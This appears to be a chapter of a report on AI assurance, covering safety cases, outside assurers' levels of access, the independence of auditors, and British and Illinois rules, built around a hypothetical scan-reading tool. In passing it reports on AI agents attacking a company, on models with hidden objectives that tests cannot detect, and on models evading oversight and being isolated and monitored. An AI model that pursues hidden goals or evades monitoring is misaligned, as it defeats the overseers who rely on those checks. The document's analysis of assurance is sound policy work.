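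Writing the statements exposed some gaps. The team member responsible for the safety argument admitted to knowing only what role the controls' claimed performance played in the argument, although the decision depended on that performance. The same person felt uneasy that the five controls seemed to leave nothing out. Elsewhere the team reports that it found no pathological coherence. The unease may have been groundless, but people using the method are supposed to investigate that kind of signal.

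### How much one person can be expected to understand

Large organisations will find these tests hard to apply. Barrett and colleagues imagine a chief executive who relies on a technical director, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. Each may have good reasons to trust the next, but a mistake by the engineers could still reach the chief executive. Barrett and colleagues leave open how a chief executive without technical training could show that such reliance is justified.

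Passing the tests would not show that the system is safe either. The head of radiology might explain her case perfectly, predict how any change would affect it and find every planted error, yet the case could still omit a danger that nobody had thought of. Understanding the case makes her more likely to notice such a danger and know what to do about it, but does not change the evidence about the tool.

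Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, assumes that nobody will ever fully understand systems in which AI agents write and approve software. He asks organisations to be accountable for the limits of what they understand. They should state the scope and assumptions of their understanding, let others inspect the evidence, make someone responsible, list what remains unknown, keep all this up to date, and ensure people can use it to intervene. A hospital could meet these conditions without any one person grasping the whole case. This is easier to achieve than what Bloomfield wants, but perhaps less useful to a head of radiology who has to decide whether to keep using the tool.

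The two approaches fit together fairly well. Her list of what she does not understand would meet one of Dykstra's conditions. With any personal test, she may pass in January and be out of date by June, and his demand for upkeep would help with that.

### How AI developers use safety cases

Developers of the most capable AI models recently took up safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk, and recommended safety cases as one way to do this. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, Anthropic planned to write an "affirmative case" that would identify the most pressing risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels.

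Customers have gained little from this so far. Barrett and colleagues report that AI developers, unlike makers of train and car parts, do not supply safety cases that buyers could build into their own. Such a safety case would state the conditions under which the developer's claims hold and the known ways the model fails. The head of radiology would have learned from it that the tool had never been exposed to data from a hospital that used portable scanners for everyone.

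OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, two months after a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

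The guidelines include some protection against confirmation bias. According to Bu Shuqing's Wallstreetcn article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, once a team has written its case, someone from another team must write a dissent, looking for weaknesses in the argument and estimating the risk separately. The training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing all affected training at once if it finds a new problem, such as a security flaw, that could undermine the case.

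This allows a defeater to stop work, which the Nimrod's safety case did not. But whoever writes the dissent and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI has since arranged for four outside groups to examine its models, to complement its safety cases. The guidelines are also narrow. They cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

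David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay in October 2026 about how the company rushes from one launch to the next. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he blames the culture rather than a missing rule, and thinks AI companies should work more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, a rule requiring safety cases could produce the kind of document Haddon-Cave criticised, because people in a hurry to launch would write it to get permission.

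OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on isolating and monitoring the model. After release, the company relies more on the model's own good behaviour. A safety case for release would therefore need stronger evidence about the model itself, which is harder to get than evidence about isolation and monitoring.

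## Independent checks by outside assurers

The head of radiology discovered the problem with the scanner's mark because she had the tool, 600 saved scans and engineers who could edit them. A patient has none of these, and neither does a small clinic that buys the same tool next year. They have to rely on an assurer, a person or body that assesses a system and reports on it, and that is often independent of the developer. The report's value depends on how much the developer let the assurer see and on whether the assurer is competent and honest.

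### What an assurer can learn at each level of access

Seth and Sankarapu, who argued that tests cannot show that a model has no hidden objective, rank access on a five-level scale adapted from work by Stephen Casper and colleagues. The first four levels would give an assurer the following for the scan-reading tool, with each level adding to the one before:

| Level | What the assurer gets | What she could find out |
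|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The chance to run the tool on scans she chooses | How many urgent scans it misses, and whether blacking out a corner changes the ranking |
| Documents | Records of the tool's design, training data and tests | That most urgent scans in the training data came from portable scanners, if the company recorded it |
| Partial internals | The tool's internal activity, usually under a confidentiality agreement or on a secure computer | Whether the tool detects the type of scanner, and whether altering that activity changes the ranking |
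| Full access | The weights, the training data and the training process | Whether the shortcut appeared in training, and whether retraining on different scans removes it |

At the fifth level, state officials examine the system under their own legal authority, as in China. This level is defined more by who does the checking than by how much they see, so it doesn't fit well at the top of the scale.

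More access doesn't always mean better evidence. The hospital exposed the shortcut using outputs alone, but only because a radiologist had noticed where the urgent scans came from. An assurer with no records might never think of testing that corner of the image. Documents could give her the idea, if the company kept them honestly. Interpreting internal activity and weights takes skill and time.

Assurers probably need information from every level. According to ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), the UK government says they need information ranging from a system's inputs and outputs to its parameters and the procedures for changing it. The government suggested technical tools, standards and guidelines to help assurers get this information, but none of these would force a company to provide it.

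### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu examined 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary codes, a vetoed bill and AI companies' own safety frameworks. For each, they judged what level of access to AI systems its accepted evidence seems to assume. They then judged what level four established evaluators, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), routinely got under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They call any shortfall in the evaluators' access an audit gap.

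They coded an instrument green if outsiders can already do the checking, amber if special access arrangements could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not in use at scale. They rated 16 of the 21 instruments amber and three red, and gave a United Nations resolution no colour. The three red instruments are the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, California's SB 53 on the most advanced models, and the vetoed Californian bill that preceded it. Their text mentions four red rows, but their table has three.

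One EU rule requires that the people overseeing a system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu point out that the rule sets no standard of faithfulness, so a saliency map could satisfy it. A company might therefore comply by using guided backpropagation, which did badly in the random-weights test.

Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, was the only instrument coded partly green. It mostly covers properties that outsiders can measure from outputs, such as robustness to specified inputs and bias within stated limits. A government can therefore narrow the gap by asking developers to prove less, and this may be more honest than demanding proof that nobody can check.

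The coding rests heavily on judgement. Only four of the 21 rows were checked against the original legal texts, and the others rely on secondary sources. The colours also do not always follow from the definitions. California's SB 53 and South Korea's AI law have the same access code, outputs plus documents, yet SB 53 is red and the Korean law is amber. The paper rates SB 53 red because outputs and documents cannot establish the claims about catastrophic risk that the law calls for. This is the paper's earlier argument about the limits of testing, and it would apply to any instrument that asks for such claims. The paper reports that recolouring five disputed rows would not change its overall finding, but no recolouring could change it while that argument stands. The comparison is more useful as a list of mismatches than as a measurement. Both authors work for Lexsi Labs, a company in the field,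 and may have a commercial interest in the kind of evidence they recommend.

They propose a voluntary pilot. A developer would make a specific claim, for instance that its model reliably refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons. It would support the claim with three kinds of evidence: a probe, an experiment that alters the model's activity, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside assurer would repeat the analysis in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer where the assurer can run the model but not copy it, and would publish the result even if the claim failed. They think the first two kinds of evidence are feasible now for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Models above about 400 billion parameters are still prohibitively expensive to run in an enclave, so the pilot would leave out many of the models that worry lawmakers most.

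### A prototype from Carnegie Mellon

Access also matters for ordinary systems, where an assurer has to decide whom to interview, what to ask and how to grade the answers. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, offer a prototype from Carnegie Mellon University with four parts:

- A chart of who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first proposal to monitoring after launch.
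- Interview questions for six groups: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and the people whom the system affects.
- A grid for grading each aspect of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading", with separate grades for how people did it and how it turned out.
- A template for the final report.

The report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest means that the assurer had too little access to evaluate the system. The other three mean that the system falls short of baseline expectations, meets them, or meets best practice. The lowest grade is a sensible addition because it lets readers tell a bad system from one that the assurer could not evaluate.

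The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems. One labelled business documents at a large company, which had already abandoned it, and the other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They found that the company had built the document tool because it was eager to show that it was doing something with AI. The tool's designers had not properly consulted the employees who would use it, and one interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for". A user at the housing agency wanted to know how the model affected people's lives but had no way to find out.

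An accuracy test would not have revealed either problem. But the interviewees already knew about both, and a good journalist might have got the same answers without a grid. Kim and colleagues accept that less formal reviews can find similar faults, but argue that a standard method also lets people compare systems. They did not test whether two assurers would give the same system the same grade.

The researchers also collected no data, performance results or documentation from either system. On their own scale, an assurer with so little evidence would presumably have to report inadequate access. They interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one user doubted that such people would understand the questions. Two experts from large financial companies thought the method was sound and easy to learn, but they had only heard a ten-minute presentation and had not used it. The researchers say that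 showing the method works would take a randomised study over several years, in which organisations act on the recommendations and assurers return to check whether the systems have improved.

The researchers recommended starting assurance early, partly because of staff turnover. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and one user found it hard to recall work done long before. An assurer who arrives after launch may find that the people who chose the training data have left.

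### Who pays the assurer

Suppose the company that sells the scan-reading tool pays an assurer £50,000 to assess it. If she reports that the tool relies on a scanner's mark, the company may hire someone else next year, and other companies may hear that she is difficult. She can keep her clients without lying by testing the tool on the scans the company suggests and describing the results accurately.

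Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* argues that even rigorous evaluations may fail to build trust if people doubt the assurer's impartiality, competence or professionalism. The organisation, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together, recommends a skills framework, regular assessments of competence, public registers of members, peer review and published disciplinary decisions. It also wants assurers to carry professional insurance once insurers offer it. These measures would help to catch an incompetent or dishonest assurer. They would do less about one who words her findings gently to avoid upsetting a client, because peers reviewing her file would find that every statement in it was true. Paying her from a fund that the company doesn't control would directly address her motive for doing so. Partnership on AI takes a step in this direction by asking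 funders to support assurers in non-profit and public-interest work.

Financial auditors have long had most of these safeguards, yet some have failed badly. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Enron went bankrupt the next year after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Congress then created a body to inspect auditors and barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist.

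These cases show that formal independence is not enough, even in a profession with examinations, agreed standards and a legal right to see the books. AI assurers mostly lack all three. The cases don't show that audits are useless, since nobody can count the frauds that auditors deterred.

### Britain's attempt to build a profession

The UK government counted 524 companies in the British AI assurance market in 2024. The market was worth about £1 billion a year, but independent firms made up a relatively small part of it. In its September 2025 roadmap, the government considered three ways to vouch for the quality of assurers, and ICAEW lists the drawbacks of each. Certifying individual assurers depends on courses and qualifications that mostly do not exist yet. Certifying procedures, such as a test for bias, is expensive for small firms, and the procedures may go out of date. Accrediting whole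 firms requires technical standards, which are still few and narrow.

The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the national accreditation service had not accredited any of the existing certifications, and that assurance firms struggled to find qualified staff. Accountants have a general standard for assurance work, ISAE 3000, which covers how to plan and report on an engagement but does not specify how many missed scans are acceptable.

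The government decided to start with individual assurers rather than firms because, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) explains, it thought the market too young for general requirements that firms could be certified against. In June 2026 it launched a consortium under BCS, the professional body for IT. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* lists three tasks for the consortium's first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a map of the information that assurers need from clients. At that point Britain had no agreed list of competencies for assurers and no professional body to uphold standards. techUK's *One year on*, published around the roadmap's first anniversary, reports that all three tasks were still in progress.

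techUK is the technology industry's trade association, and it leads the consortium's industry advisory group, which speaks for companies that build, buy and use AI. Those companies know what information they hold and what an inspection would cost them. They are also the companies that assurers will inspect, so they have a reason to prefer a code that asks little of them.

The government has put more money into measurement than into the profession. It gave £10.5 million to a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory. ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes this as part of an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* announced a further £120 million for AISI, partly to test new systems and develop technical standards. Better standards could eventually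 remove the main obstacle to accrediting firms.

### What the law requires

AISI examines some of the most advanced models before their release, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make developers provide them. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A developer or a foreign government can therefore interrupt the checks, perhaps just when a model is most worrying. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives the European Commission stronger powers. The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model when a developer's documents are not enough, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model, including its source code.

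Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* reports that an Illinois act signed in July 2026 is the first in the country to require annual independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. The requirement starts in 2028 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, take in more than $500 million a year. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the attorney general and the state's emergency agency will get the full reports, and the public will get redacted summaries.

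The auditors will check whether a developer complies with its own safety framework. This is verification without validation, because the developer writes the specification. The act does list what a framework must cover, including the risk that a model evades oversight inside the company. The developer must also publish the framework, so critics can object if its commitments are too weak. But the developer hires the auditor, which gives the auditor an incentive to be lenient, as Enron's auditor had.

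CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quotes TechNet, an industry group, which objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the House, replied that small specialist firms and the large accountancy firms could do the work. His reply addresses who could carry out the audits, but not TechNet's complaint that they would lack agreed standards to audit against. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, or 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to commission an audit.

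The company behind the scan-reading tool is presumably far too small for the Illinois act to cover. Before she signs the contract, when she has the most bargaining power, the head of radiology could still ask for a term that lets an assurer of her choice run the tool on the hospital's scans and read the training records. techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* makes a similar suggestion for energy, water and transport operators, which mostly buy their AI, and adds that buyers can save money by reusing assurance evidence. Ten hospitals could split the fee of one assurer, who would then have no reason to please the company. Each hospital would still have to test the tool on its own patients.
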